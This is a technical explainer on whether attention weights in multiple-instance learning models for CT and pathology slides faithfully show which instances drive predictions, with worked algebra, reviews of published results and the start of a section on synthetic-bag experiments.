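# Do attention weights in multiple-instance learning show which instances drive a prediction?

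## How attention pooling works and why its weights are read as a map

Multiple-instance learning (MIL) is a kind of machine learning used when collections of items are labelled but the individual items are not. For example, a hospital archive may record that a head CT scan showed bleeding inside the skull without recording which of the scan's cross-sectional images, or slices, showed it. A MIL model trains on these scan-level labels and learns to predict the label of a new scan. Many MIL models also compute an attention weight for each slice, a number that sets how much the slice counts in the model's summary of the scan. Researchers often colour the slices, or in pathology the regions of a tissue slide, by these weights and present the picture as a map of the evidence behind the prediction. They disagree about whether the weights can be read this way.

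### Bags, instances and the standard assumption

In multiple-instance learning, the scan is called a bag and each slice is called an instance. Dietterich and colleagues coined the term "multiple-instance learning" in 1997, according to the survey *An Aggregation of Aggregation Methods in Computational Pathology* (2022). They were studying drug activity. A molecule can take several shapes, and it has the desired effect if and only if at least one of them binds to the target, so the molecule is the bag and its shapes are the instances.

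Medical images have the same structure, with larger bags. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) released 21,744 head CT scans for a 2019 competition, and each scan is a bag of 20 to 60 slices. In digital pathology, the bag is a whole-slide image, a gigapixel scan of a tissue sample, and the instances are small square patches that software cuts from it. CAMELYON16, a public set of these slides, averages about 8,800 patches per bag.

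The standard MIL assumption ties the two levels of label together. Write $y_k = 1$ if slice $k$ shows bleeding and $y_k = 0$ if it does not, for slices $k = 1, \dots, K$. The label of the scan is then

$$y = \max_{k} \, y_k .$$

A bag is positive if and only if at least one of its instances is positive. For a scan of 40 slices, the label "no bleeding" means that all 40 slices are negative, while "bleeding" rules out only the case where every slice is negative and leaves $2^{40} - 1$ possible combinations of slice labels, about a trillion. The instances that carry the signal for a positive label are called key instances, and they are hard to find from bag labels alone.

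Bleeding fits this assumption well because a lesion is visible in particular slices (on average, 12 in a row in the RSNA scans). Other labels fit it less well. Harvey, Loevlie and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Multi-Dataset Benchmark of Multiple Instance Learning for 3D Neuroimage Classification* that the signs of Alzheimer's disease are probably spread across many slices, and that the diagnosis depends on more than the image. It is not obvious what a key instance would be for a label like that.

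### From slices to a prediction

A typical MIL model has three parts: an encoder, a pooling step and a classifier.

The encoder turns each slice into a list of numbers, called its embedding. In their benchmark, Harvey and colleagues mostly used a vision transformer already trained on ImageNet, a large general-purpose image collection. They froze it, so training on the scans didn't change it. It outputs 768 numbers per slice.

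Scans differ in length and the classifier needs an input of fixed size, so the pooling step merges the slice embeddings $h_1, \dots, h_K$ into a single bag embedding $z$. Two old ways of doing this have nothing to learn. Max pooling takes the largest value in each position $m$ of the embeddings, and mean pooling takes the average:

$$z_m = \max_k h_{km} \qquad \text{or} \qquad z = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k} h_k .$$

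Ilse, Tomczak and Welling (2018), in *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning*, objected that these rules are fixed in advance and cannot adapt to the task. They proposed a weighted average whose weights come from a small neural network, and the resulting model, now usually called ABMIL, is the standard one:

$$z = \sum_{k} a_k h_k, \qquad a_k = \frac{\exp\left(w^\top \tanh(V h_k)\right)}{\sum_{j} \exp\left(w^\top \tanh(V h_j)\right)} .$$

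Here $V$ is a matrix and $w$ a vector, and the model learns both. Reading from the inside out, $V$ mixes the numbers in the embedding, tanh squeezes each result into the range from −1 to 1, and $w$ combines them into one score for the slice. The fraction is a softmax: it exponentiates the scores and divides each by their total, so that the weights are positive and sum to one. A slice's score depends on that slice alone. The other slices enter only through the denominator. (Ilse and colleagues also offered a "gated" version, which multiplies the tanh term by a second learned factor between 0 and 1, because tanh is nearly a straight line for small inputs and might limit what the network can learn.)

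The classifier turns $z$ into a probability that the scan is positive. Training compares that probability with the scan's label and adjusts $V$, $w$ and the classifier to reduce the error. It uses no slice labels, so the attention weights take whatever values help predict the scan labels correctly.

Suppose a bag has three slices, and each slice's embedding has two numbers. The first is high when something in the slice looks like fresh blood, and the second tracks something irrelevant, such as the amount of bone in view. Let $V$ be the identity matrix, which leaves the embeddings unchanged, and let $w = (3, -1)$. If slice 2 has the embedding $(1.5, 0.4)$, its score is $3 \tanh(1.5) - \tanh(0.4) = 2.34$. The other two scores are computed the same way.

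| Slice | Embedding | Score | exp(score) | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.1, 0.8) | −0.37 | 0.7 | 0.05 |
| 2 | (1.5, 0.4) | 2.34 | 10.3 | 0.68 |
| 3 | (0.6, 0.2) | 1.41 | 4.1 | 0.27 |

Slice 2 scores 0.92 higher than slice 3, and the exponential turns that difference into a ratio, so slice 2 gets $e^{0.92}$, or about 2.5, times the weight of slice 3. The bag embedding is 0.05 × (0.1, 0.8) + 0.68 × (1.5, 0.4) + 0.27 × (0.6, 0.2), or about (1.2, 0.4).

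Now let the classifier compute $2z_1 - z_2 - 1$ and pass the result through a sigmoid, the S-shaped function that maps any number to a probability. The attention-pooled bag gets 1.0, a probability of 0.73. Mean pooling would give the embedding (0.73, 0.47) and a probability of exactly 0.50, since the two duller slices dilute the bloody one. Max pooling would give (1.5, 0.8) and 0.77, from an embedding that belongs to no actual slice: its first number comes from slice 2 and its second from slice 1. (In practice a model trained with each kind of pooling would learn its own classifier, so the comparison only illustrates the mechanics.)

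Unlike ABMIL, two later designs let slices influence one another. *TransMIL* (Shao, Bian and colleagues, 2021) passes the embeddings through self-attention layers, where each slice's embedding becomes a weighted mixture of all the others. A step between the layers encodes position. The classifier's input is an extra "class token" that combines information from the whole bag. TransMIL therefore has no single softmax over slices like ABMIL's, and anyone who wants a map has to extract one from the self-attention matrices.

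*Sm* (Castro-Macías, Morales-Álvarez and colleagues, 2024) builds on the observation that neighbouring instances tend to share a label. For example, a slice next to a bleeding slice probably shows blood too. Its smooth attention pooling, SmAP, works like ABMIL but first pulls the embeddings of neighbouring slices towards each other by a learned amount.

All of these models pool first and then classify. A model can also classify each slice first and then pool the predictions. In the three-slice example, the same classifier gives the slices probabilities of 0.17, 0.83 and 0.50, and their attention-weighted average is 0.71, close to the earlier 0.73. Harvey and colleagues found that the two orders usually gave about the same whole-scan accuracy across four datasets of brain scans. Individual differences in AUROC (the chance that the model ranks a random positive scan above a random negative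 one) reached 0.05, with uncertainty of a similar size. TransMIL cannot classify first because it uses self-attention.

The order does change the intermediate outputs. Classifying first produces a prediction for every slice, while pooling first produces only the weights, which don't reflect how the classifier then uses each slice's embedding. *Multiple Instance Learning for WSI* (Afonso, Bhawsar and colleagues, 2024) compared ABMIL with a related "additive" model that multiplies each patch by its weight, scores the result and then sums the scores. On detecting lung tumours, ABMIL had an AUROC of 0.97 and a modified additive model had 0.96. So a model can provide a score per patch without losing much accuracy, at least on an easy task.

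### The 2018 case for reading the weights

When Ilse and colleagues proposed attention pooling, a developer who wanted to know which instances mattered had to classify each instance before pooling. Earlier studies had found that the instance-level predictions of such models were inaccurate and that different MIL methods disagreed about the same instances. Ilse and colleagues thought pooling first gave better bag predictions, but it gave no instance scores. They intended attention pooling to combine the strengths of both approaches, for the practical reason that doctors would like to see regions of interest along with a diagnosis. Ilse and colleagues also read the European data protection law then coming into force as giving people a right to an explanation of automated decisions.

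In the abstract, they claimed that attention "provides insight into the contribution of each instance to the bag label". In the methods section, they wrote more cautiously that, ideally, a positive bag's high weights should go to the instances likely to be positive themselves, and that the weights can serve as a "proxy" for the scores of an instance classifier. The qualifier "ideally" is needed because the training objective contains no term that enforces this.

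Their first piece of evidence came from bags of handwritten MNIST digits, where a bag was positive if it contained at least one 9, a digit they chose because it is easy to confuse with a 4 or a 7. In the positive bag of 13 digits that they displayed, every 9 had a high weight. The second came from 100 images of colon tissue in which experts had marked 22,444 cell nuclei by type. The instances were 27-by-27-pixel patches around the nuclei, and an image was positive if it contained any epithelial cells, the type in which colon cancer begins. Ilse and colleagues multiplied each patch by its attention weight to make a heatmap and compared it with the expert markings. They reported "substantial matching", and noted that a model that classified each patch before pooling identified only a small subset of the positive patches.

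This was a reasonable demonstration for a paper mainly about classification, but it was weak evidence for a general claim about contributions. The comparison was by eye, on selected examples, and the main results tables cover only bag predictions. Ilse and colleagues also rescaled the weights before drawing the heatmap, so that the smallest became 0 and the largest 1. For the three slices above, this would turn 0.05, 0.68 and 0.27 into 0, 1 and 0.35. The brightest patch in such a heatmap is always fully bright, whether it holds two thirds of the attention or barely more than its neighbours.

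Later papers adopted the format. Shao and colleagues showed a TransMIL heatmap beside an outlined kidney tumour and called their consistency a sign of "great interpretability". In 2024, Castro-Macías and colleagues complained that most MIL papers judged localisation by looking at attention maps but always measured classification numerically. *Initialization matters in few-shot adaptation of vision-language models for histopathological image classification* (2026) describes attention scores as identifying the patches most relevant to the diagnosis, and still supports this with the visible overlap between a heatmap and a region that pathologists had outlined.

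### What people use the maps for

*Beyond Attention Heatmaps* (Jamshidi Idaji, Hense and colleagues, 2026) reports that attention is the most common source of heatmaps for MIL models in pathology, largely because the model already computes the weights.

One use of attention maps is auditing medical models, which are prone to learning from artefacts, staining differences or patient demographics instead of disease. *xMIL* (Hense, Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues, 2024) describes the typical sanity check as asking whether the model focuses on the diseased area when it makes a diagnosis.

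Heatmaps are also used for discovery. MIL models can predict some things that pathologists cannot reliably see, such as certain gene mutations or a patient's survival, and a heatmap might reveal which tissue patterns make these predictions possible. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues cite a study that used heatmaps to find visible tissue markers of a gene-expression signature associated with response to immunotherapy.

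The third use is saving labour. Harvey, Loevlie and Hughes (2026), in *Normal Guidance is what Attention Needs*, write that models for 3D scans often have to learn from scan labels because expert slice labels are expensive. Sixty neuroradiologists annotated the RSNA head CT collection, which has 752,803 slices. Scan labels are far cheaper. For two sets of brain MRI scans in the earlier benchmark, software extracted them from reports clinicians had written anyway. If attention weights could stand in for slice labels, a hospital could get slice-level results from records it already has.

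### Two meanings of "localise"

These uses ask different things of a map, though papers tend to use the same word, localisation, for all of them.

Weights can replace slice labels only if they are high on the slices that experts would mark as positive and low on the rest. This property, label agreement, measures how well the map matches the patient, regardless of how the model reached its prediction. To be useful for auditing a model, the weights have to rank slices by their effect on the model's output, so that removing a highly ranked slice changes the prediction more than removing a low-ranked one. This is called faithfulness, and a map can be faithful even when the model's prediction is wrong. Discovering a new pattern requires faithfulness first, because experts have no labels for it yet, and then separate evidence that the pattern is biologically real.

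Other papers draw similar distinctions under different names. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), a paper about language models, separates faithfulness from "plausibility", or how convincing an explanation is to people. Innani, You and colleagues distinguish "causal validity" (whether disturbing the highlighted region changes the prediction) from "causability" (whether the explanation fits what pathologists know) in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026). They say that a model can have either without the other and that clinical trust requires both.

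Much of the confusion about attention maps comes from treating label agreement as evidence of faithfulness. Afonso and colleagues write that a heatmap of attention scores lets the reader interpret which parts of an image "are responsible for the final classification", which is a claim about faithfulness. *SCALE* (2026) likewise says that attention-based models give greater weight to the regions that contribute strongly to the prediction, though it adds that the maps do not show which features of the tissue drive the decision. Since 2018, the usual evidence for such claims has been a map that resembles an expert's outline. This resemblance is label agreement, and it is easy to construct a model whose map matches the outline without showing which regions drive the prediction.

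Suppose most of the bleeding cases in a training set come from one emergency department, whose scanner leaves a faint ring pattern on every slice. One number in each embedding registers the pattern, and the classifier comes to depend only on that number. Early in training, before the classifier depended on this shortcut, the attention network learned to score bloody slices highly. Its scoring has not changed since, because the weights no longer affect the error. On a positive scan from that department, the map highlights the lesion, and a radiologist who checks it will be satisfied. But the number that registers the ring pattern is the same in every slice, say 2, so its weighted average is 2 whatever the weights are. Removing the bleeding slices would not change the prediction, and a healthy patient in the same scanner would get the same positive result.

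A heatmap that looks plausible but doesn't reflect the model is dangerous because it reassures the person whose job is to catch errors. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues warn that confirmation bias may lead practitioners to read a heatmap in line with their expectations, whether or not it reflects the model. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* suggests that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

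A map can also be faithful but score badly against slice labels. Surgeons sometimes treat bleeding in the brain by draining it through a thin tube. Suppose many of the positive training scans were taken after such an operation, and the model learns to detect the tube, which is visible in a few slices near the top of the head. Those slices get high attention weights, and removing them flips the prediction to negative, so the map is faithful. But it scores badly, possibly worse than chance, against slice labels that mark the blood lower down. An auditor would want this map because it makes the shortcut easy to see.

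Poor label agreement also doesn't always mean that the model has learned something spurious. Hense and colleagues studied a model that predicts from tumour slides whether head and neck cancers involve human papillomavirus (HPV). Using an explanation method other than attention, they found that the model's evidence for infection lay at the tumour's border. A pathologist saw a higher density of lymphocytes, a type of immune cell, in that area. This is a known though not universal sign of HPV in these tumours, so an outline of the tumour would have been the wrong reference for judging the map.

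## What the arithmetic of attention pooling does and does not guarantee

When ABMIL has a linear classifier, a few lines of algebra show exactly what each slice adds to the prediction, and it is not the slice's attention weight. This case is common. For example, Harvey and colleagues put a linear classifier on frozen slice embeddings in all the CT experiments of *Normal Guidance is what Attention Needs*.

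### Weight times value

Write the classifier as a vector $c$ and a constant $b$, so that the score before the sigmoid is $c^\top z + b$. Replacing $z$ with the weighted average of the slice embeddings gives

$$s = b + c^\top \sum_j a_j h_j = b + \sum_j a_j v_j, \qquad v_j = c^\top h_j .$$

The value of slice $j$, $v_j$, is positive if the slice's features count towards bleeding and negative if they count against it. The slice contributes $a_j v_j$ to the score, but an attention heatmap shows only $a_j$.

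In the three-slice example of the previous section, the values are −0.6, 2.6 and 1.0, and the contributions are −0.03, 1.77 and 0.27. The weights rank the slices in the same order as the contributions, but the formula does not guarantee this. Suppose another bag has values $v = (4, -1, 0)$, weights $a = (0.2, 0.5, 0.3)$ and $b = 0$. The score is 0.8 − 0.5 + 0 = 0.3, which gives a probability of 0.57, so the model predicts bleeding. All of the support for that prediction comes from the first slice, which has the least attention, while the second slice counts against it despite having half of the attention.

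Removing a slice from the bag confirms this. ABMIL's attention scores for the other slices stay the same, and the softmax rescales their weights to sum to one. Without slice 1, the remaining weights become 0.625 and 0.375. Without slice 2, they become 0.4 and 0.6.

| Slice | Value | Attention weight | Contribution | Score without the slice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | −0.625 |
| 2 | −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.6 |
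| 3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.43 |

Removing slice 1 flips the prediction to negative, while removing the most attended slice makes the model much more confident of bleeding. Slice 3 contributes nothing, but its removal still raises the score from 0.3 to 0.43, because its attention passes to the other two. In general, if $\bar v = \sum_j a_j v_j$ is the weighted average value of the bag, removing slice $k$ lowers the score by

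$$\frac{a_k}{1 - a_k}\,(v_k - \bar v).$$

So a heavily weighted slice affects the score only if its value differs from the bag's average. This is why removing slices changed nothing in the earlier ring-pattern example, where all the values were equal.

The formulas guarantee that, as long as the values are not huge, an instance with almost no attention contributes almost nothing, and removing it changes almost nothing. An attention map can therefore rule out individual instances, but not large groups of them. On a slide with 8,800 patches, 8,000 patches with a weight of 0.0001 each would look blank on a heatmap but together hold 80% of the attention.

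A slice's contribution depends on how the constant $b$ is treated. Because the weights sum to one, the score also equals $\sum_j a_j (v_j + b)$, which spreads $b$ over the slices. In the previous section's example $b$ was −1, so slice 3 contributes 0.27 if $b$ is kept separate and 0 if it is spread over the slices. Removing a slice changes the score by the same amount either way, so removal is the safer test.

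### Different weights, same score

Suppose three slices have the values $v = (3, 1, 2)$. The weights $(0.5, 0.5, 0)$ and $(0, 0, 1)$ both give a score of 2 (again with $b = 0$), yet the two maps have no highlighted slice in common. (A softmax never outputs an exact zero, but it can come as close as needed.) With $K$ slices, fixing the total weight and the score typically leaves $K - 2$ independent directions in which the weights can move, or 38 for a scan of 40 slices.

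Training does not remove this freedom, because the loss depends on the attention weights only through the bag's score. Two attention networks that give every training scan the same score have the same loss, even if only one of them highlights the blood.

Still, training does push the weights in a particular direction. Let $e_k$ be the attention score of slice $k$ before the softmax, $y$ the scan's label and $p$ the predicted probability. For the usual cross-entropy loss, gradient descent pushes $e_k$ in proportion to

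$$(y - p)\; a_k\,(v_k - \bar v).$$

On a positive scan, this raises the attention on slices with above-average values. If the classifier has learned to give high values to slices that show blood, attention will tend to shift towards those slices, which is probably why so many attention maps look sensible.

The push has limits, though. It follows the classifier's values even when these come from a shortcut, and it fades once the model classifies the scan confidently. It is also weak for any slice that already has little weight. If twelve bleeding slices have equal values, the score is the same however they divide the attention, and a slice that starts ahead tends to pull further ahead because the push is proportional to $a_k$. On a negative scan the sign reverses, and attention moves towards the slices with the lowest values. (All of this happens through one shared attention network, so each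 actual update is a compromise between many slices and scans.)

Afonso and colleagues found a practical example of this freedom. Their additive model concentrated its attention more narrowly than ABMIL did. They attributed this to the LeakyReLU activation in its attention network, which does not cap large positive values as ABMIL's tanh does. They then built a version with tanh, which detected lung tumours just as accurately. If they are right about the cause, the choice of activation function partly determined the width of the bright area on the attention map without affecting accuracy on this task.

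### Sign, total, mixing and non-linearity

Attention weights are never negative, so they cannot show whether an instance supports the prediction or counts against it. Javed, Juyal and colleagues (2022), in *Additive MIL*, give the example of benign tissue that resembles cancer. A model may need to attend to this tissue to count it as evidence against cancer, and the heatmap will then colour it just like a tumour.

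The problem gets worse with several classes, because ABMIL computes one set of weights for all of them. If the model sorts kidney tumours into three subtypes, a patch with a high weight might support any of the three. Hense and colleagues point out that a slide can also contain evidence for opposite predictions. When a model predicts survival, for example, a strong immune response suggests a longer life, while an aggressive growth pattern suggests a shorter one.

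The weights also have to sum to one in every bag, including bags with no positive instances. In a healthy scan of 40 slices, some slice still receives the highest weight, and on a rescaled heatmap it looks as bright as a slice with a real bleed.

For the same reason, attention weights from different scans are not comparable. Suppose each slice showing blood has an exponentiated attention score of 10 and each clean slice has 1. If one slice out of 40 shows blood, it gets 10/49, or 0.20, of the attention. If twelve show blood, each of them gets 10/148, or 0.07. A threshold of 0.1 would flag the one slice in the small bleed but none of the twelve in the large one.

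In TransMIL, self-attention mixes the slices before pooling, so each pooling weight applies to a mixture of slices rather than to one slice. Suppose self-attention replaces the embedding of slice 1 with 0.3 of itself plus 0.7 of slice 2, and leaves slice 2 unchanged. If pooling then weights the two positions 0.9 and 0.1, slice 2 contributes 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.73 of the result, but the attention map would show 0.9 on slice 1. SmAP has a milder form of this problem, since it blends each slice only with its neighbours.

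Finally, the sum $\sum_j a_j v_j$ describes the score only when the classifier is linear. Suppose the classifier outputs $\max(0, x - 0.5)$ and two tumour patches each add 0.4 to $x$. Together they produce an output of 0.3, but either one alone produces 0, so there is no unique way to divide the output between them.

Some papers attribute the problem mostly to this last gap. Sun, Tessier and colleagues (2025) write in *Label-free Concept Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Histopathology* that low-attention patches can contribute substantially because of the non-linear activations in MIL networks. *Prototype-Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Whole Slide Image Classification* (2025) says that interpretable models address the faithfulness problem by making the relationship between attention and prediction linear. But the bag with values (4, −1, 0) had a linear classifier,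 and its least attended slice decided the outcome. Linearity makes the contributions easy to compute, but it doesn't make them equal to the attention weights. The image branch of Sun and colleagues' model has a linear classifier, so it could rank patches by contribution, but it picks its top patches by attention alone.

### The "attention is not explanation" dispute

Researchers in language processing have argued about the same question. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied models that embed the words of a text, average the embeddings with softmax weights and pass the average to a linear layer. ABMIL has the same structure, with slices in place of words. They reasoned that weights that explain a prediction should agree with other measures of importance, and that changing the weights should change the prediction.

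They first shuffled the weights among the words of each text 100 times, leaving the embeddings unchanged. The output often barely moved, even when one word had held most of the attention. They then searched for weights that kept the output within 0.01 of the original but differed as much as possible from the original weights, and frequently found some close to the maximum possible difference. For one negative film review, the original weights highlighted the word "waste" and the alternative highlighted "was", with effectively the same prediction. Shuffling did, however, change the positive predictions of a model that detected diabetes from hospital notes, probably because a few words are very strong signs of the disease.

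Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that the answer depends on what counts as an explanation, and that a fair test has to involve the whole model. They proposed four tests:

- Replace the learned weights with equal ones and see whether accuracy falls.
- Retrain with different random seeds to see how much the weights vary anyway.
- Freeze the learned weights, insert them into a simpler model and see whether they help it.
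- Train a complete model to make the same predictions with different attention, rather than altering the weights one text at a time.

The simpler model performed badly when Wiegreffe and Pinter inserted adversarial weights into it, which suggests that the ordinary weights had captured something useful about the words.

Jain and Wallace's argument that different attention weights can give the same prediction applies unchanged to MIL, because the arithmetic is identical. The main objection, which they partly concede, is that the attention network might never produce the alternative weights. This objection also applies to MIL, because ABMIL uses one network to score every slice of every scan, and two slices with the same embedding always get the same score. The network may therefore be unable to produce alternative weights for one scan without ruining the predictions for others.

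If shuffling the weights doesn't change the score, that also doesn't show that the instances are unimportant. When the values are (6, 0, 0) and the weights are equal, shuffling the weights leaves the score at 2, but removing the first slice lowers it to 0.

The correlations that Jain and Wallace measured apply less consistently to multiple-instance learning. They compared attention with gradients (how strongly the output responds to a small change in each word) using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and around 0 when they are unrelated. Their main encoder was a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that mixes information between words, but they also tried one that embeds each word separately.

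| Task | τ with mixing (BiLSTM) | τ with separate embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 0.34–0.36 | 0.60–0.61 |
| Newsgroup posts | 0.07–0.21 | 0.75–0.79 |
| Diabetes notes | 0.40–0.42 | 0.75 |

ABMIL with separately encoded slices resembles the right-hand column and TransMIL the left, so these results are worse news for TransMIL maps.

The right-hand column makes attention look somewhat better than it should, however, because Jain and Wallace blocked the gradient from passing through the attention network. For separately embedded words, this leaves the attention weight as a factor in the gradient itself. Correlations with the effect of leaving a word out, a more direct test, were also about 0.375 higher on average without mixing. But both measures ignore direction, so neither can detect when the most attended instance counts against the prediction.

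In MIL, mean pooling is the counterpart of the equal-weights test. Javed and colleagues report AUROCs for mean pooling and ABMIL, respectively, of 0.707 and 0.750 on CAMELYON16, 0.925 and 0.946 on lung cancer subtypes, and 0.980 and 0.978 on kidney cancer subtypes. They give no error bars, so the first two gaps may be partly noise. On the kidney task, learned weights brought no visible benefit, so treating their map as the reason the model is accurate would be unwise.

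The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Jain and Wallace showed that different attention maps can produce the same score. A particular trained model's map may still be informative, but finding out requires testing that model.

### Models that compute a score for each instance

One response is to change the model so that it outputs contributions directly. Javed and colleagues proposed the additive model that Afonso and colleagues later tested. With $\psi$ as the classifier, its score is

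$$s = \sum_j \psi(a_j h_j) \qquad \text{instead of} \qquad s = \psi\Big(\sum_j a_j h_j\Big).$$

If $\psi$ is linear, this changes only how many times the constant $b$ is added. If $\psi$ is a neural network, each patch now has its own positive or negative score for each class, and the scores add up to the output.

These scores can help with debugging. In one slide, the model misclassified a different kidney cancer subtype as chromophobe. The attention map highlighted a piece of adrenal gland but didn't show which subtype that tissue supported. The additive map showed that the model had mistaken the gland for chromophobe tumour.

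In tests by Javed and colleagues, making ABMIL additive lowered its AUROC slightly on lung subtypes, from 0.946 to 0.941, but raised it from 0.978 to 0.983 on kidney subtypes and from 0.750 to 0.846 on CAMELYON16. They suggest that the additivity constraint may reduce overfitting.

They also claim to prove that additive scores are proportional to Shapley values. An instance's Shapley value, a concept from game theory, is the average change in the prediction when that instance is added to the bag, taken over all possible orders of adding the instances one by one. Jang and Kwon (2024), in *Are Multiple Instance Learning Algorithms Learnable for Instances?*, objected that the proof treats an attention-weighted embedding as if it depended on only one instance, although its weight depends on the whole bag.

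The bag with values (4, −1, 0) shows that the objection is correct. Its additive scores are 0.8, −0.5 and 0. If the model recomputes the weights for every partial bag, and an empty bag scores 0, the Shapley values are 2.15, −1.47 and −0.38, which are not proportional to those scores. The claim of proportionality holds only if the weights stay fixed when instances are added or removed.

Kondepudi, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Health system learning enables generalist neuroimaging models*, went further and put the classifier before the attention. They wanted to show which regions of a brain scan supported a diagnosis, and found that standard ABMIL could not separate where the model looks from whether the region counts for or against the diagnosis. Their version gives each instance $i$ a classification score $\psi_k(h_i)$ for each class $k$, and computes a separate set of attention weights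 for every class:

$$s_k = \sum_i \alpha_{ik}\, \psi_k(h_i).$$

This supplies the sign and the class that ABMIL's weights lack, but only the product of weight and score is a contribution. The loss still depends only on the sum of these products, so a weight of 0.5 with a score of 2 is interchangeable with a weight of 0.25 with a score of 4. The embeddings also come from NeuroVFM, a 3D transformer that processes many patches of a scan together, so an embedding can carry information from elsewhere in the head, much as in TransMIL.

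The main drawback of adding up instance scores is that the model may miss interactions between instances. Hense and colleagues argue that these interactions matter for predicting gene mutations, which may alter the tumour, its surroundings and the healthy tissue in ways that are informative only when considered together.

The limit is easy to derive for classify-first models that compute attention slice by slice, and for ABMIL with a linear classifier. The softmax denominator is positive, so the score has the same sign as $\sum_j \exp(e_j)(v_j + b)$, to which each slice adds a fixed amount no matter what else is in the bag. Suppose a scan should be positive if it shows exactly one of two findings, and the other slices add up to −1. Each finding must then add more than 1 to make the total positive. Together they add more than 2, so the model wrongly predicts positive when both are present.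 A non-linear classifier after pooling, or self-attention before it, can avoid this limit, but both make contributions hard to read.

Javed and colleagues acknowledged the loss of flexibility but found no practical example of it. Jang and Kwon may have found an artificial one, using bags of ten handwritten digits in which each bag's label depended on a combination of digits, such as a 1 without a 7. Additive MIL reached a macro-F1 (an accuracy measure averaged over the classes) of 0.53, against 0.77 for ABMIL. But a classify-first model reached 0.75, so adding up instance scores cannot fully explain the gap.

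### Theory on learning instance labels from bags

A separate question is whether training on bag labels can teach a model to label instances at all. Early theory was mostly about labelling bags. *Multi-Instance Multi-Label Learning* (2008) reports that axis-parallel rectangles, a simple family of rules, can be learned when the instances in a bag are independent, but that learning them is NP-hard, meaning probably infeasible in general, when the instances are dependent. Neighbouring CT slices, for example, are dependent.

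Jang and Kwon used the PAC framework ("probably approximately correct") to extend this kind of theory to instances. In this framework, an algorithm learns a task if, given enough data, its error is very likely to come close to the lowest error that its family of predictors allows. They assume that a MIL algorithm learns bags in this sense. Their condition for it to learn instances too is that the lowest achievable bag error equals a weighted sum of the lowest achievable instance errors:

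$$\inf R_{\text{bag}} = \sum_i \alpha_i \inf R_i, \qquad \sum_i \alpha_i = 1 .$$

(For independent instances, they use a plain sum.) From this they derive a necessary condition that is easier to check: information from outside an instance must not enlarge the set of predictors available for that instance. They conclude that attention pooling and additive pooling fail, because both multiply the embedding by a weight that depends on the whole bag. Classifying first and weighting afterwards, which they call conjunctive pooling, passes. They compared the models on digit bags with known instance labels:

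| Model | Score | Learnable for instances? | Bag AUROC | Instance AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABMIL | $\psi(\sum a_j h_j)$ | No | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| Additive | $\sum \psi(a_j h_j)$ | No | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| Conjunctive | $\sum a_j \psi(h_j)$ | Yes | 0.95 | 0.95 |

TransMIL had the best bag AUROC, 0.96, but its instance AUROC was 0.54, barely above chance. The theory also implies that an instance's position should be used to compute the attention weights and not the instance's prediction. *LadderMIL* (2025) has since used the necessary condition in a proof about instance-level learning.

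Jang and Kwon's experiment is more convincing than their theory. They define an instance's error by comparing its prediction with the bag's label, so a slice without bleeding from a patient who has a bleed counts as an error unless the model calls it positive. Someone who wants slice labels needs a different measure of error. Their proof for dependent instances also relies on an inequality that requires a bound on how far each term can vary, but in place of that bound they use the terms' average, which they take to be zero.

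The theory's learnability results also conflict when the classifier is linear. Because the weights sum to one, $\psi(\sum a_j h_j)$ and $\sum a_j \psi(h_j)$ are the same function, with the same predictions and loss, yet under the theory the first is unlearnable and the second is learnable. They differ in which number a developer takes as the result for a slice. A developer using ABMIL with a linear classifier can also take $\psi(h_j)$ as the result for each slice, without retraining.

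## Experiments on synthetic bags with known key instances

The algebra of attention pooling shows that a trained model's weights can mislead, but not how often they do. Researchers can use synthetic bags to help estimate this, because they build the bags themselves and know which instances are key.

### What synthetic bags can and cannot settle

When attention disagrees with an expert's labels on a real scan, it is hard to tell why. The attention may be wrong, the expert may have missed something, or the model may have found a real sign that nobody marked. Synthetic bags rule out the last two explanations because their key instances are known. Researchers can also calculate the best score any method could reach on these bags, which helps them tell whether a low score comes from a bad model or a hard task.

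In the simplest synthetic tasks, positive and negative bags differ only in their key instances. A model that classifies these bags correctly must be using the key instances, since there is no scanner artefact or other shortcut to use instead. If an accurate model's attention weights agree poorly with the instance labels, that is therefore also evidence that the weights don't faithfully show which instances drive its predictions. The same disagreement would not be evidence of this on hospital scans, where the model could be using a shortcut.

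Synthetic bags are less realistic because the researcher decides how many key instances each bag has and how clearly each one stands out. The results can depend heavily on both choices. A synthetic experiment can show that a failure happens and why, but its failure rate does not apply to CT.

The term "key instance" is simple only under the standard MIL assumption. In a task from *Model Agnostic Interpretability for Multiple Instance Learning* (2022), bags of handwritten digits are classified by whether they contain an 8, a 9, both or neither. In one example, attention correctly highlighted the 9s, as did MILLI, an explanation method that scores instances separately for each class. But only MILLI showed that the 9s supported the class "contains a 9" and counted against "contains neither". In *CAR-MIL*, Chraki, Marza and colleagues (2026) found that ABMIL's attention scored 86.8 out of 100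 for finding supporting digits, but 53.1 once refuting digits counted as well.

### Accurate models with poor attention

Haab, Deutschmann and Rodríguez Martínez (2022), in *Is Attention Interpretation?*, carried out an early systematic test. They built bags of 250 instances from three kinds of data, each with a population of unimportant instances and two populations that could matter:

- In the Gaussian data, an instance is four random numbers with a standard deviation of 1. They centre on (0, 0, 0, 0) for unimportant instances, (1, 1, 1, 1) for population 1 and (−1, 1, 1, 1) for population 2.
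- In the MNIST data, an instance is an image of a digit. Population 1 is the 3s, population 2 is the 9s, and the other digits are unimportant.
- In the single-cell data, an instance is a real cell from a breast tumour, described by measurements of 27 proteins. The two populations are types of basal cell, which indicate a more dangerous tumour, and the unimportant cells are luminal cells.

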